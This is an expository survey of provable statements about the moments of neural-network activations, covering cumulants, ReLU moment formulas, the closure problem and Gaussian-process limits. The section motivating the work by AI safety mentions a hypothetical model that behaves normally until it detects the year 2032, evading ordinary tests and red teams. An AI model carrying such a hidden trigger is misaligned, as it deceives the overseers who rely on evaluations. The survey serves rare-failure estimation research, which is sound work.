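# Provable statements about the moments of activations and outputs in large neural networks

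## Statements about moments and the ways to certify them

When a neural network's inputs are random, each of its activations and outputs is random too, with its own mean, variance and distribution. Researchers usually study these distributions by running the network on many inputs and taking averages. They have also tried to prove statements about them, such as that the mean of an output lies between two numbers, or that an output crosses a threshold on fewer than one in a billion inputs. Such proofs are fairly easy when the distributions are Gaussian or when the network is a simple enough function of its input. Networks used in practice meet neither condition, and what one can still prove about them depends heavily on which quantity is random and how strong a guarantee one wants.

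### A network small enough to work by hand

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) alternates between mixing its incoming numbers into weighted sums, using a matrix of weights, and applying a non-linear function to each sum separately. Winer and Hanin (2025), in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians*, call the weighted sum at a neuron its pre-activation and the value after the non-linear function its activation. A layer is a row of neurons that operate in parallel. The width n is the number of neurons in a layer, and the depth L is the number of layers between input and output. The most common simple non-linear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

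Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden layer of width 2. Let the pre-activations be z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, let the activations be a₁ = max(z₁, 0) and a₂ = max(z₂, 0), and let the output be y = a₁ + a₂. The input (3, 1) gives pre-activations 4 and 2 and output 6. The input (1, 3) gives 4 and −2, so the second neuron contributes nothing and the output is 4. Larger MLPs repeat the same pattern. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write one with L hidden layers as

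M(x) = W⁽ᴸ⁺¹⁾ φ( W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ φ( W⁽¹⁾ x ) ⋯ ),

where each W is a weight matrix and φ acts on every coordinate. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain MLPs as one of their components.

### Moments, cumulants and the Gaussian

Now let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussians. Both pre-activations are then Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. The activations are not Gaussian, since each is zero with probability 1/2.

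A moment is the average of a power of a random quantity, or of a product of several. For the activation a₁, a closed formula gives a first moment (the mean) of 1/√π ≈ 0.564, a second moment of 1, and a third moment of about 2.257. The variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean, so the variance of a₁ is about 0.682. Covariance extends this to two quantities X and Y and is defined as E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], where E stands for the average.

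Cumulants carry the same information in a different arrangement, in which each order holds only what the lower orders leave unexplained. The rule that links them to moments runs over partitions: list every way to split the variables into groups, multiply one cumulant κ per group, and add up. Up to order three this gives

E[X] = κ[X]

E[XY] = κ[X, Y] + κ[X] κ[Y]

E[XYZ] = κ[X, Y, Z] + κ[X] κ[Y, Z] + κ[Y] κ[X, Z] + κ[Z] κ[X, Y] + κ[X] κ[Y] κ[Z].

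So the first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance or covariance. Setting all three variables in the last line to a₁ gives a third cumulant of 2.257 − 3 × 0.564 × 0.682 − 0.564³, or about 0.92. For a Gaussian, the third and all higher cumulants are zero.

That property makes Gaussians convenient, because the means and covariances determine everything else. For four Gaussian variables with mean zero and covariances Kᵢⱼ, the average of the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ is K₁₂K₃₄ + K₁₃K₂₄ + K₁₄K₂₃, with one term for each way to pair them up, and the same pairing rule (Wick's theorem) gives all higher moments. A jointly Gaussian layer of 1,000 neurons would need 1,000 means and 500,500 variances and covariances. Without the Gaussian assumption, there are another 167 million distinct third-order cumulants and some 42 billion of fourth order. If a distribution has any non-zero cumulant beyond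 the second, it has infinitely many, so any finite set of cumulants leaves some out. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) relies on a weaker assumption, that in wide networks with random weights the higher cumulants are small and shrink with their order, so the first few describe the distribution well.

Some theorems compare whole distributions instead of single moments, often using the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand of total weight one, this is the least average distance the sand must be carried to turn one heap into the other. If two distributions are within 0.01 of each other, their means differ by at most 0.01. However, a small distance can hide differences in rare events. Moving a millionth of the probability by one unit changes a distribution by at most a millionth in this distance, so two distributions can be extremely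 close even if one produces a certain bad value once in a million draws and the other never does.

### Two ways of not being quadratic

The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic polynomial. With mean zero, it is a constant minus ½ Σ (K⁻¹)ᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ, where K is the covariance matrix. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin add a small fourth-degree term to this polynomial, with a coefficient of size ε. They find that this term makes the fourth cumulant non-zero, in proportion to ε, and also changes the covariance. They expand averages under the new density in powers of ε because these averages generally have no closed form. For random networks, ε is of the order of one over the width. The method requires a distribution close to Gaussian. The distribution of a single ReLU activation is far from Gaussian, because half of its probability is at zero, so it has no density to take the logarithm of.

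Suppose the network were a quadratic function of its input, f(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c, with A symmetric and x standard Gaussian. Its mean would be the trace of A (the sum of its diagonal entries) plus c, its variance would be twice the trace of A² plus the squared length of b, and similar expressions in higher powers of A would give every further cumulant. The output of such a function is usually not Gaussian, so a non-Gaussian output does not by itself prevent us from computing every cumulant exactly.

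Those formulas fail for a ReLU network because it consists of linear pieces joined at kinks. The small network above equals 2x₁ where both neurons are on, x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ where only one is, and 0 where neither is. Computing the exact mean by brute force requires integrating over every piece. Wu and colleagues ran many of their experiments on networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256. Such a network has 1,024 neurons and up to 2¹⁰²⁴ on/off patterns.

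### What is random

Three quite different things can be random in a statement about a network's output.

The average can be taken over random weights with the input held fixed. For example, if a coin toss sets each of the small network's two output weights to +1 or −1, and the input is (3, 1), the average output is 0. Physicists call averages of this type annealed, and most of the mathematical theory of deep learning concerns them.

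The network can also be fixed and the inputs random. With both output weights equal to +1, the small network has a mean output of 2/√π, about 1.13, over standard Gaussian inputs. Wu and colleagues call an average over inputs for one particular network a quenched average, and warn against confusing it with an annealed average. Winer and Hanin describe studying fixed networks on random inputs as the opposite of what much of the earlier theory did.

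A language model's reply can also vary when the network and prompt are both fixed, because the model usually draws it at random, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A statement might then say that a given model writes a harmful reply to a given prompt twice in 100,000 attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate such probabilities in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and criticize current safety evaluations for looking at the distribution of inputs while ignoring the randomness of the output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead have the model always emit its most likely token, so the input is the only source of chance.

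A theorem about random weights does not, by itself, establish anything about a given network on random inputs. In the coin-toss example, the output averaged over the tosses is 0 at every input, not only at (3, 1). But the four equally likely networks have mean outputs of 1.13, −1.13, 0 and 0 over Gaussian inputs, so the theorem gives no information about the mean of the first network.

One might expect great width to iron this out. Jonasson (2026), in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks*, gives a proof that it need not. In his networks each neuron outputs only the sign, +1 or −1, of a weighted sum plus a bias (a constant added to the sum), and all weights and biases are Gaussian. By symmetry the average over weights is zero at every input. The mean output of a given network over its inputs is a different quantity, and its variance from one network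 to the next tends to 1 − 2v as the width grows, where v is the solution between 0 and 1 of

v = (2/π) arcsin √( v / (1 + c) )

and c is the variance of the bias relative to that of the weighted sum. For c = 1, v is about 0.21 and the variance about 0.58. Typical networks of this kind thus lean heavily towards one answer, with a mean output around 0.76 in size, although the ensemble as a whole leans nowhere. The result requires the depth to grow slightly with the width, though not too fast, and the inputs to spread over many possible strings.

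The same theorem contains a trap in the other direction. Compare the output at an input with the output at a perturbed copy of it. Over random weights and random inputs together, the covariance of the two outputs also tends to 1 − 2v, which looks like evidence that the networks respond steadily to small changes. It splits into two parts, however:

covariance over both = average covariance within a network + covariance between the networks' mean outputs.

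Jonasson proves that, for a broad class of perturbations, the within-network part tends to zero. The perturbation therefore leaves almost no correlation within nearly every network, and the whole covariance comes from differences in average output between networks.

Extending a statement about random weights to individual networks requires a statement about pairs of inputs. The variance of the mean output across networks equals the covariance of f(x) and f(x′) over the weights, averaged over independent inputs x and x′. When this variance is small, most randomly drawn networks have a mean output close to the ensemble's. This result does not cover every draw, and training does not produce weights by independent draws.

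### Why anyone wants such statements

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the fullest practical case for studying these moments. It considers a hypothetical powerful AI engineering assistant that is almost always harmless but must never propose something like a doomsday device. If a detector outputs 1 for a catastrophic proposal and 0 otherwise, the probability of such a proposal is the mean of the detector's output over project descriptions. This mean is a first moment of the larger network that combines the assistant and the detector.

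If that probability is one in a billion, a million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of finding a single case. Yet users query these models billions of times a day, as Angell and colleagues point out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a model that looks safe in a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it is widely deployed. Sampling provides little information about probabilities this small. With N samples and a true probability p, the observed frequency has a typical squared error of about p/N, while a guess of zero has a squared error of p². The guess is therefore the better estimate when p is below 1/N.

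The rare case may also become common. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests run now don't trigger the abnormal behavior, but every input might trigger it in 2032. A red team, which searches for inputs that cause harm, could also miss it.

The mean and variance of an internal score give only a loose bound on the probability of an extreme value. Suppose a proposal is catastrophic when the score lies at least six standard deviations from its mean. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance, bounds the chance by 1/36, or nearly 3%. For a Gaussian score, the chance is about two in a billion. The difference comes entirely from the shape of the distribution, and closing the gap requires bounds on high moments. A proof that the 36th moment is no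 larger than a Gaussian's would lower the bound to roughly two in a hundred million.

Joint behaviour matters just as much. The Alignment Research Center considers a catastrophe that needs 20 internal features to be active at once, each with probability 1/100, and estimates its probability as (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate assumes the features are independent. If a single cause activates all 20 together, the probability is 1/100, which is also consistent with the 20 separate probabilities.

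### Grades of assurance

Claims about moments differ in how strongly they are supported. The strongest support is a proof that a bound holds with certainty for a network's specific weights and input distribution. The claim that the small network's mean output is 2/√π has such a proof.

A theorem that holds on average over weights gives a weaker guarantee about any one network. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm, which reads a network's weights and estimates its mean output, has a small squared error on average over random networks. So at most one network in a hundred can have a squared error above a hundred times that average, but the theorem does not identify which networks these are. It also applies only in the limit of large width and to polynomial non-linear functions. The Center concedes in its own account, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, that the theorem provides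 no guarantee at any particular width, so the evidence at particular widths had to come from experiments on ReLU networks.

Samples support a third sort of claim, a confidence statement. If N independent test inputs produce no failure, one can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. This works for a network of any size, however it was trained, and requires no understanding of its internals. However, the tests must come from the same distribution as the inputs one cares about, and the procedure can give a false bound up to one time in twenty. Both a confidence statement and a proof for the given network count as certificates, because each comes with a guarantee that one can state in advance.

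All other methods give estimates. One of the simplest that the Alignment Research Center proposes replaces the true distribution of each layer with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and carries it through to the output. The result may be excellent, but it has no error bound for the specific network. Researchers judge such methods by experiment, and Wu and colleagues compared theirs with the result of 2³⁴ samples, about 17 billion. That many samples would contain about 17 occurrences of an event with probability one in a billion, enough for a rough check, but most likely none of an event with probability one in a trillion.

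## Exact moments through one layer, and why they are lost at the next

For a network with fixed weights and a Gaussian input, exact formulas give the means and covariances of the first hidden layer's activations. They hold at any width and require no sampling or assumptions about how the weights were obtained. They no longer apply at the second hidden layer because its input is not Gaussian.

### The linear step

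A layer first forms the pre-activations z = Wx + b. Their mean is W E[x] + b, and their covariance matrix is W Σ Wᵀ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of x. Higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one copy of the weight matrix for each index:

κ[zᵢ, zⱼ, zₖ] = Σ Wᵢₚ Wⱼᵣ Wₖₛ κ[xₚ, xᵣ, xₛ], summed over p, r and s.

This property, called multilinearity, holds for every distribution whose cumulants exist. The bias b changes only the mean. In a linear step, cumulants of z depend only on cumulants of x of the same order, so the third cumulants of z depend only on the third cumulants of x. If x is Gaussian, z is therefore Gaussian.

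### One neuron through ReLU

From here on, φ denotes the standard normal density and Φ its distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Let z be Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let a = max(z, 0). Then

E[a] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ)

E[a²] = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ).

The mean can be derived by writing z = μ + σt, with t standard normal. Only values of t above −μ/σ contribute. The μ term gives μ times the probability of that range, which is Φ(μ/σ). The σt term gives σ times the integral of tφ(t) over the same range, which equals φ(μ/σ) because tφ(t) is the derivative of −φ(t).

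For a standard normal input, the mean is φ(0) ≈ 0.399 and the second moment is 1/2, so the variance is about 0.341. The third moment is 2φ(0) ≈ 0.798, so the third cumulant is about 0.326. Dividing the third cumulant by the cube of the standard deviation gives a skewness of about 1.64. Skewness measures asymmetry, does not depend on scale, and is zero for a Gaussian.

### Two neurons and the Hermite expansion

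Covariances between neurons are harder because they require an integral over two correlated Gaussians. The standard tool is the Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are mutually uncorrelated under a Gaussian. The first few are He₀ = 1, He₁ = t, He₂ = t² − 1, He₃ = t³ − 3t and He₄ = t⁴ − 6t² + 3. A function g of a standard normal t then has the form

g(t) = c₀ + c₁ He₁(t) + (c₂/2!) He₂(t) + (c₃/3!) He₃(t) + …, with cₖ = E[g(t) Heₖ(t)].

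For ReLU, the coefficients c₀ to c₄ are 0.399, 0.5, 0.399, 0 and −0.399. Stopping the series at degree d gives the polynomial of degree at most d that is closest to g in mean squared error under the Gaussian.

The expansion turns the two-dimensional integral into a simple sum. For standard normals t and u with correlation ρ, the average of Heⱼ(t) Heₖ(u) is zero unless j = k, in which case it is k! ρᵏ. The covariance of g(t) and g(u) is therefore the sum of cₖ² ρᵏ / k! over k ≥ 1. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, prove the general version for any means and variances:

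Cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) = Σ (ρᵏ/k!) (σᵢᵏ ∂ᵏmᵢ/∂μᵢᵏ) (σⱼᵏ ∂ᵏmⱼ/∂μⱼᵏ), summed over k ≥ 1,

where m is the mean activation as a function of the pre-activation's mean μ. The theorem covers any function that acts on each neuron separately, as long as m and its derivatives exist. In practice one needs only a formula for the mean, which one then differentiates repeatedly.

For two ReLU neurons whose pre-activations are standard normal with correlation 1/2, the first four terms of the covariance series are 0.125, 0.0199, 0 and 0.0004. Their sum, 0.1453, matches the exact covariance to four decimals. Wright and colleagues kept this correlation and varied both means between −5 and 5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for an approximation that Anqi Wu and co-authors proposed in 2019.

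The series converges much more slowly when ρ is close to 1. For a neuron paired with itself, ρ is 1 and the first term gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too low. At ρ = 1/16, the first term is within about 2% of the exact value. Wu and colleagues point out that in wide random networks the covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks like 1/√n, while the variance of a single neuron does not shrink. They compute the variances with a separate exact formula, because the error from cutting off the series would not shrink with width as it does for the covariances.

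### Closed formulas, including residual layers

Many modern networks use residual layers, in which a linear copy of the input bypasses the non-linear function and joins its output. Such a layer computes g(Ax + b) + Cx + d. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, derive the exact mean and covariance of this layer for several functions g, without an infinite series. The means are short enough to list, for a pre-activation with mean μ and variance ν and with s = μ/√(1 + ν):

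| Function g | Mean of g | Mean slope of g |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | μ Φ(μ/√ν) + √ν φ(μ/√ν) | Φ(μ/√ν) |
| GELU, xΦ(x) | μ Φ(s) + ν φ(s)/√(1 + ν) | Φ(s) + μ φ(s)/(1 + ν)^(3/2) |
| Probit, 2Φ(x) − 1 | 2Φ(s) − 1 | 2φ(s)/√(1 + ν) |
| Sine | e^(−ν/2) sin μ | e^(−ν/2) cos μ |

The last column is needed because of the bypass. The bypass's contribution to the layer's covariance depends on the covariance between g(z) and a second Gaussian variable y. By Stein's identity, a form of integration by parts, Cov(g(z), y) equals Cov(z, y) times the average slope of g.

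The covariance of two activations is longer. For ReLU, write hᵢ = μᵢ/σᵢ. The average product is

E[a₁a₂] = (μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂) Φ₂ + μ₂σ₁ φ(h₁) Φ(r₂) + μ₁σ₂ φ(h₂) Φ(r₁) + σ₁σ₂ (1 − ρ²) φ₂,

with r₂ = (h₂ − ρh₁)/√(1 − ρ²) and r₁ the same with the indices exchanged. Here φ₂ and Φ₂ are the density and distribution function of two standard normals with correlation ρ, evaluated at (h₁, h₂). Φ₂ has no elementary expression, so Kuang and Lin reduce it to a one-dimensional integral that a computer evaluates quickly to high accuracy.

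Kuang and Lin present their covariance formulas as the first in closed form, which overstates their novelty for ReLU. Alfadly, Bibi and colleagues had already derived the exact variance of a network with one ReLU layer, for Gaussian inputs with any mean, in *Network Moments* (2020), and Kuang and Lin's appendix refers to a 1990 derivation by the statistician Bengt Muthén. Their treatment of residual layers and of functions such as GELU is a clearer advance.

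For a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian input, these formulas give provable values for the mean and variance of the output for the network's specific weights, trained or not, up to rounding and the accuracy of the numerical integral. They do not cover softmax, which transformers use in their attention layers to turn a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Each softmax output depends on all the inputs, and Kuang and Lin regard the exact moments of softmax as an open problem.

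### Width helps only when dependence is weak

A neuron in the next layer receives a weighted sum of many activations. This sum may be close to Gaussian even though the individual activations are not. This is easy to check with cumulants, because the cumulants of independent variables add.

The sum of n independent copies of the ReLU activation with skewness 1.64 has skewness 1.64/√n. Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the variance to the power 3/2, and both the third cumulant and the variance grow in proportion to n, so the original skewness is multiplied by n/n^(3/2). The result is 0.164 for 100 neurons and 0.016 for 10,000. If all n terms are the same neuron's activation, the sum is n times that activation, and its skewness is 1.64 for any n.

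Real layers lie in between. Suppose one shared Gaussian source gives every pair of pre-activations a correlation of 0.5. As n grows, the independent parts average out and only the effect of the shared source remains, so the skewness of the sum tends to about 1.45. Even with a correlation of 0.01, the limit is about 0.24, which is higher than the skewness for a hundred independent neurons. Weights of both signs can cancel much of the shared part, but nothing guarantees this for trained weights.

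Ignoring the dependence between neurons can also give the wrong variance. Kuang and Lin consider a network that copies a standard normal input into m neurons and averages them. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. A method that treats the neurons as independent gives a variance of 1/m, which is too small by a factor that grows without limit as the layer widens.

### The closure problem

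Suppose we know the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a second-layer pre-activation exactly, and want the mean of the activation that follows. Expanding the non-linear function in Hermite polynomials around μ gives, formally,

E[g(z)] = c₀ + (c₃/6) × skewness + (c₄/24) × excess kurtosis + …,

where the coefficients now depend on μ and σ, and the excess kurtosis is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance. The term c₀ is the answer for a Gaussian. The terms of order one and two vanish because the mean and variance already match. All later terms involve cumulants of order three and above, so even the simplest moment of the second layer depends on the full list of cumulants of its input. The same happens at every further layer. Physicists and statisticians call this a closure problem: the equations for the low moments always contain higher ones, and no finite set of them is complete.

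Treating a neuron's input as Gaussian causes a large error in a chain of two neurons. Suppose the first computes a = max(x, 0) from a standard normal x, and the second computes max(a − 1, 0). The second neuron's output equals max(x − 1, 0), which has an exact mean of 0.0833. Replacing a − 1 with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance gives 0.0460, little more than half the exact value. Including the skewness term raises the estimate to 0.0846, and including the next term raises it to 0.0854, slightly further from the exact mean. The series need not converge for a distribution this far from Gaussian. If 100 independent neurons feed the second neuron, scaled to keep the mean and variance the same, the skewness term is ten times smaller.

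Algorithms that track third and higher cumulants from layer to layer try to move the cut-off to a higher order, but they still have to drop the cumulants above it. *A Complete Characterisation of ReLU-Invariant Distributions* (2021) explains that the output distribution of a general network has no closed form. Kuang and Lin add that evaluating it exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects an efficient exact method that works for every network.

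### Why stacked quadratic layers are no easier

Quadratic functions of a Gaussian escape the closure problem. Let x be standard normal and A a symmetric matrix. Rotating the coordinates turns xᵀAx into a sum of λᵢyᵢ², where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and the yᵢ are independent standard normals. The k-th cumulant of a squared standard normal is 2ᵏ⁻¹(k − 1)!. Cumulants of independent terms add, and multiplying a variable by λ multiplies its k-th cumulant by λᵏ, so

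κₖ(xᵀAx) = 2ᵏ⁻¹ (k − 1)! tr(Aᵏ).

A network with one layer of squaring neurons and a linear output has this form, so the formula gives all its cumulants.

With a second quadratic layer, the output is a polynomial of degree four in x, and the formula no longer applies. After L layers the degree is 2ᴸ, which is over four billion at L = 32. The mean is still a finite sum of Gaussian moments, but the sum becomes impractically long. A general polynomial in ten inputs has 66 coefficients at degree 2 and about 1.5 billion at degree 32, the degree after five quadratic layers.

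The moments also grow very quickly. Repeatedly squaring a standard normal variable gives means of 1, 3, 105 and 2,027,025 after one to four squarings, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ after five. Rare large inputs dominate these averages. Exact formulas for one quadratic layer, like those for one ReLU layer, therefore do not provide a way to handle deep networks.

### Refitting a Gaussian at every layer

The usual response to the closure problem is the Gaussian substitution that the Alignment Research Center also proposes, with the mean and covariance matched again at every layer. Researchers call this moment matching or assumed density filtering. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), for example, uses it to estimate how a classifier responds when part of its input is random. Each step is exact for its Gaussian input, but beyond the first hidden layer that Gaussian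 only approximates the true distribution.

Frey and Hinton published the mean and variance formulas for ReLU and for a step function in 1999. Gast and Roth's *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (2018) carried means and variances through deep networks but dropped the covariances between neurons. Also in 2018, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem gave an exact ReLU covariance, but only for zero-mean inputs, and replaced most of a deeper network with a linear approximation. Wright and colleagues, and Kuang and Lin, later removed these restrictions within each layer.

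Measured errors are often small. Wright and colleagues compared their method with 75,000 random samples on networks with random weights and on a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits. For the classifier's ten outputs, the sampled variance exceeded the computed variance by 0.1% to 0.9% on average, whereas the 2018 method of Bibi and co-authors was off by 38% to 73%. The sampled variance was also larger in all four random architectures, which suggests that the method slightly but systematically underestimates variance. Wright and colleagues do not establish when the Gaussian approximation is justified.

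Kuang and Lin tested their method on 36 networks with three inputs and one output, some with 5 hidden layers of width 400 and others with 20 of width 100. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a Gaussian with the true mean and variance, which is zero only if both match. At an input variance of 100, linearization, which replaces the network by its tangent at the mean input, had a median divergence ratio to their method of about 340. For two versions of the unscented transform, which runs the network on a few chosen inputs, the median ratios were about 33 and 2,000. These ratios reflect how poorly the other methods perform on strongly non-linear networks, and do not bound the error of Kuang and Lin's method.

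A separate test compared the closed formulas with the truncated series of Wright and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer and random weights rather than random inputs. On the two data sets that Kuang and Lin highlight, the series got closer to the sampled result with each added term, up to five, and the closed formulas came closest.

They also prove an error bound for small input noise. They measure the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in the average of any test function whose first four derivatives are at most 1 in size. If the input has a standard deviation of order ε, moment matching has an error of order ε⁴ at every layer, while linearization generally has an error of order ε². The proof expands the test function around the mean. Matching the mean and covariance cancels the first- and second-order terms, and the third-order term is small because the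 output's third central moment is of order ε⁴. An error made at one layer grows by at most a constant factor at each later layer.

The theorem gives only a limited guarantee. It requires non-linear functions with four bounded derivatives, so it covers GELU, probit and sine but not ReLU. The factors depend on the weights and multiply across layers, and the theorem concerns the limit of small ε rather than a particular input distribution. It also does not directly bound the probability that an output crosses a threshold, because that probability is the expectation of a function that jumps from 0 to 1, and the theorem's test functions must be smooth.

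For larger inputs the method can fail completely, as Kuang and Lin show with two neurons. The first outputs 2 for a positive standard normal input and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean 1 and variance 1. The second outputs α if it receives more than 3 and 0 otherwise, so its true output is always 0. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the first neuron's output exceeds 3 with a probability of about 2.3%, so the method predicts a mean of 0.023α. Increasing the weight α makes this error arbitrarily large.

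## Infinite-width limits of random networks

Refitting a Gaussian at every layer gives the exact answer in the limit of infinite width when the inputs are fixed and the weights are random. Each layer multiplies its input by a new, independent random matrix, which makes the next pre-activations nearly Gaussian again. The procedure is only an approximation when the network is fixed and the inputs are random.

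### The Gaussian process and its kernel

In a random network of depth L, the weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero. Each bias has variance C_b, and each weight has variance C_W divided by the width of the previous layer. This scaling keeps the pre-activations about the same size at every width. As all the hidden widths grow to infinity with L fixed, the outputs on any fixed, finite list of inputs converge in distribution to a jointly Gaussian vector with mean zero.

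Mathematicians call a random function a Gaussian process if its values at every finite list of inputs are jointly Gaussian. With mean zero, the process depends only on its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between its values at x and x′. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, state the theorem for ReLU and most other common non-linear functions g. The kernel follows layer by layer:

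K⁽¹⁾(x, x′) = C_b + (C_W/n₀) x·x′

K⁽ℓ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = C_b + C_W E[g(u) g(u′)]

Here n₀ is the number of input coordinates, x·x′ is the inner product, and u and u′ are mean-zero Gaussians with the variances and covariance that K⁽ℓ⁾ gives for x and x′. The average in the second line is the two-neuron average, which has exact one-layer formulas, so each further layer requires one more evaluation per pair of inputs.

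For ReLU with C_b = 0 and C_W = 2, the variance K(x, x) stays the same from layer to layer, and a correlation ρ between two inputs becomes

ρ′ = (1/π) ( √(1 − ρ²) + ρ (π − arccos ρ) ).

In a random ReLU network, two perpendicular inputs of equal length start with correlation 0, which rises to 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The network therefore responds more similarly to unrelated inputs as it gets deeper.

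### Why the limit is Gaussian

Suppose we know all the weights up to the last hidden layer. The output is then a sum of known numbers multiplied by independent Gaussian weights, plus a Gaussian bias, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its covariance between inputs x and x′ is

A(x, x′) = C_b + (C_W/n) Σ g(zₖ(x)) g(zₖ(x′)), summed over the n neurons of the last hidden layer.

The earlier weights are random, so A is random too. The output is a Gaussian with a random covariance, and its distribution differs from a Gaussian with fixed covariance only because A fluctuates.

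Since A is an average over n neurons, these fluctuations shrink as n grows. In the first hidden layer the neurons are independent, so the law of large numbers applies directly. In a deeper layer they are independent conditional on the previous layer, whose covariance is already close to its limit. The proof repeats this step for each layer up to the output. For one hidden ReLU layer without biases and a single input, A has mean K and standard deviation K√(5/n), which is 22% of K for 100 neurons and 3.5% for 4,096.

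Different neurons in a layer become independent in the limit. At finite width they are uncorrelated but not independent, because they share the same random A.

### From one hidden layer to general architectures

Radford Neal proved the theorem for one hidden layer in 1996. Lee and colleagues, and separately Matthews and colleagues, extended it to deep networks in 2018. According to *Universality in deep neural networks* (Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito, 2026), Boris Hanin's 2023 paper contains the first proof for deep networks with non-Gaussian weights.

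Greg Yang used Tensor Programs to extend infinite-width limits to more architectures. In its basic form, a Tensor Program describes a network as a list of instructions, each of which either multiplies a vector by a weight matrix or applies a function coordinate by coordinate to one or more vectors. The same matrix can appear several times, as in a recurrent network, which applies one matrix at every time step. The layer-by-layer argument fails for such a network because, from the second step on, the weights are no longer independent of the vector they multiply. In the Tensor Program limit, products with different matrices are independent. Two products Wh and Wh′ with the same matrix are jointly Gaussian, and the covariance between matching coordinates is the average of hᵢh′ᵢ.

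Yang's theorem covers many programs but gives no rate of convergence. In *Quantitative Gaussian-process limits of tensor programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) prove a rate for programs whose non-linear functions are Lipschitz, meaning that their slope is bounded. The error falls like one over the square root of the smallest hidden width. Their bound also applies to the hidden layers, where it limits the typical error per neuron. The basic instructions cannot express the attention layers of transformers, so Agazzi and colleagues add a restricted extension for these.

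### Distance from the limit at finite width

A limit theorem alone does not give the error at a particular width. Researchers measure this error with several distances. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The convex distance considers only events that form a convex set, and the Kolmogorov distance only events of the form "the output is at most t". None of the three can exceed 1. The Wasserstein distance defined earlier is W₁, the first of a family. W₂ uses the root-mean-square distance moved instead of the average. Two distributions with mean zero and variance 1 are at most √2 apart in W₂, because independent draws from them have an average squared difference of 2, so a bound above √2 adds no information.

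Andrea Basteri and Dario Trevisan proved a W₂ bound of order 1/√n for deep networks with Gaussian weights. The fluctuations in A are also of order 1/√n, but the true error is smaller. Suppose A is 3% too high in half of all draws and 3% too low in the other half. When we mix the two Gaussians, the errors cancel to first order, leaving an error of order 0.03². Fluctuations of order 1/√n therefore produce an error of order 1/n.

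Favaro, Hanin, Marinucci, Nourdin and Peccati proved that, for a single input, the distance between the output of a width-n random network and its Gaussian limit is at most of order 1/n in total variation and W₁. They also proved a lower bound of the same order, so this rate cannot be improved. For several inputs, their bound is only of order 1/√n, in convex distance. Trevisan proved a 1/n bound for several inputs in every Wasserstein distance, and Celli and Peccati proved one in total variation and W₂.

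The faster rate for several inputs requires an invertible kernel matrix at every layer. If the network has biases and g is continuous and not a polynomial, distinct inputs are enough. Without biases, no two inputs may be multiples of each other. Celli and Peccati prove that the constant in front of 1/n exists and does not depend on the width, but they do not compute it, so their theorem does not give a numerical bound for any actual network.

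### Weights that are not Gaussian

The sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian for any weight distribution with finite variance, a property called universality. It does not extend to the first layer, where the number of input coordinates stays fixed as the width grows, so the pre-activations keep some of the shape of the weight distribution. The kernel recursion must therefore start from the true first-layer distribution. Universality also fails for weights with infinite variance. Celli (2026) notes in *Wide neural networks with general weights* that symmetric α-stable weights, which have very heavy tails, lead to an α-stable process instead of a Gaussian one.

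Giovagnini and colleagues prove universality by replacing the weights, one layer at a time, with Gaussian weights of the same mean and variance, and bounding how much each replacement changes the average of a test function. In a Taylor expansion, the first- and second-order terms cancel because the means and variances match. The third-order terms remain, and a crude bound on them grows with the cube of the next layer's width. The Gaussian matrices already in place in the later layers smooth the test function enough to remove this growth.

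For a single input, the resulting bound is of order 1/√n in total variation and W₁. It requires only third moments of the weights, but also Gaussian biases, Gaussian first-layer weights, and a bounded activation g with three bounded derivatives, which excludes ReLU. In W₂, the theorems give a rate of only n^(−1/8) for deep networks, although the paper's introduction mentions about n^(−1/4).

In general, non-Gaussian weights cannot achieve the rate 1/n. If the output weights have a skewed distribution, the output has skewness of order 1/√n, as does a sum of n independent skewed terms.

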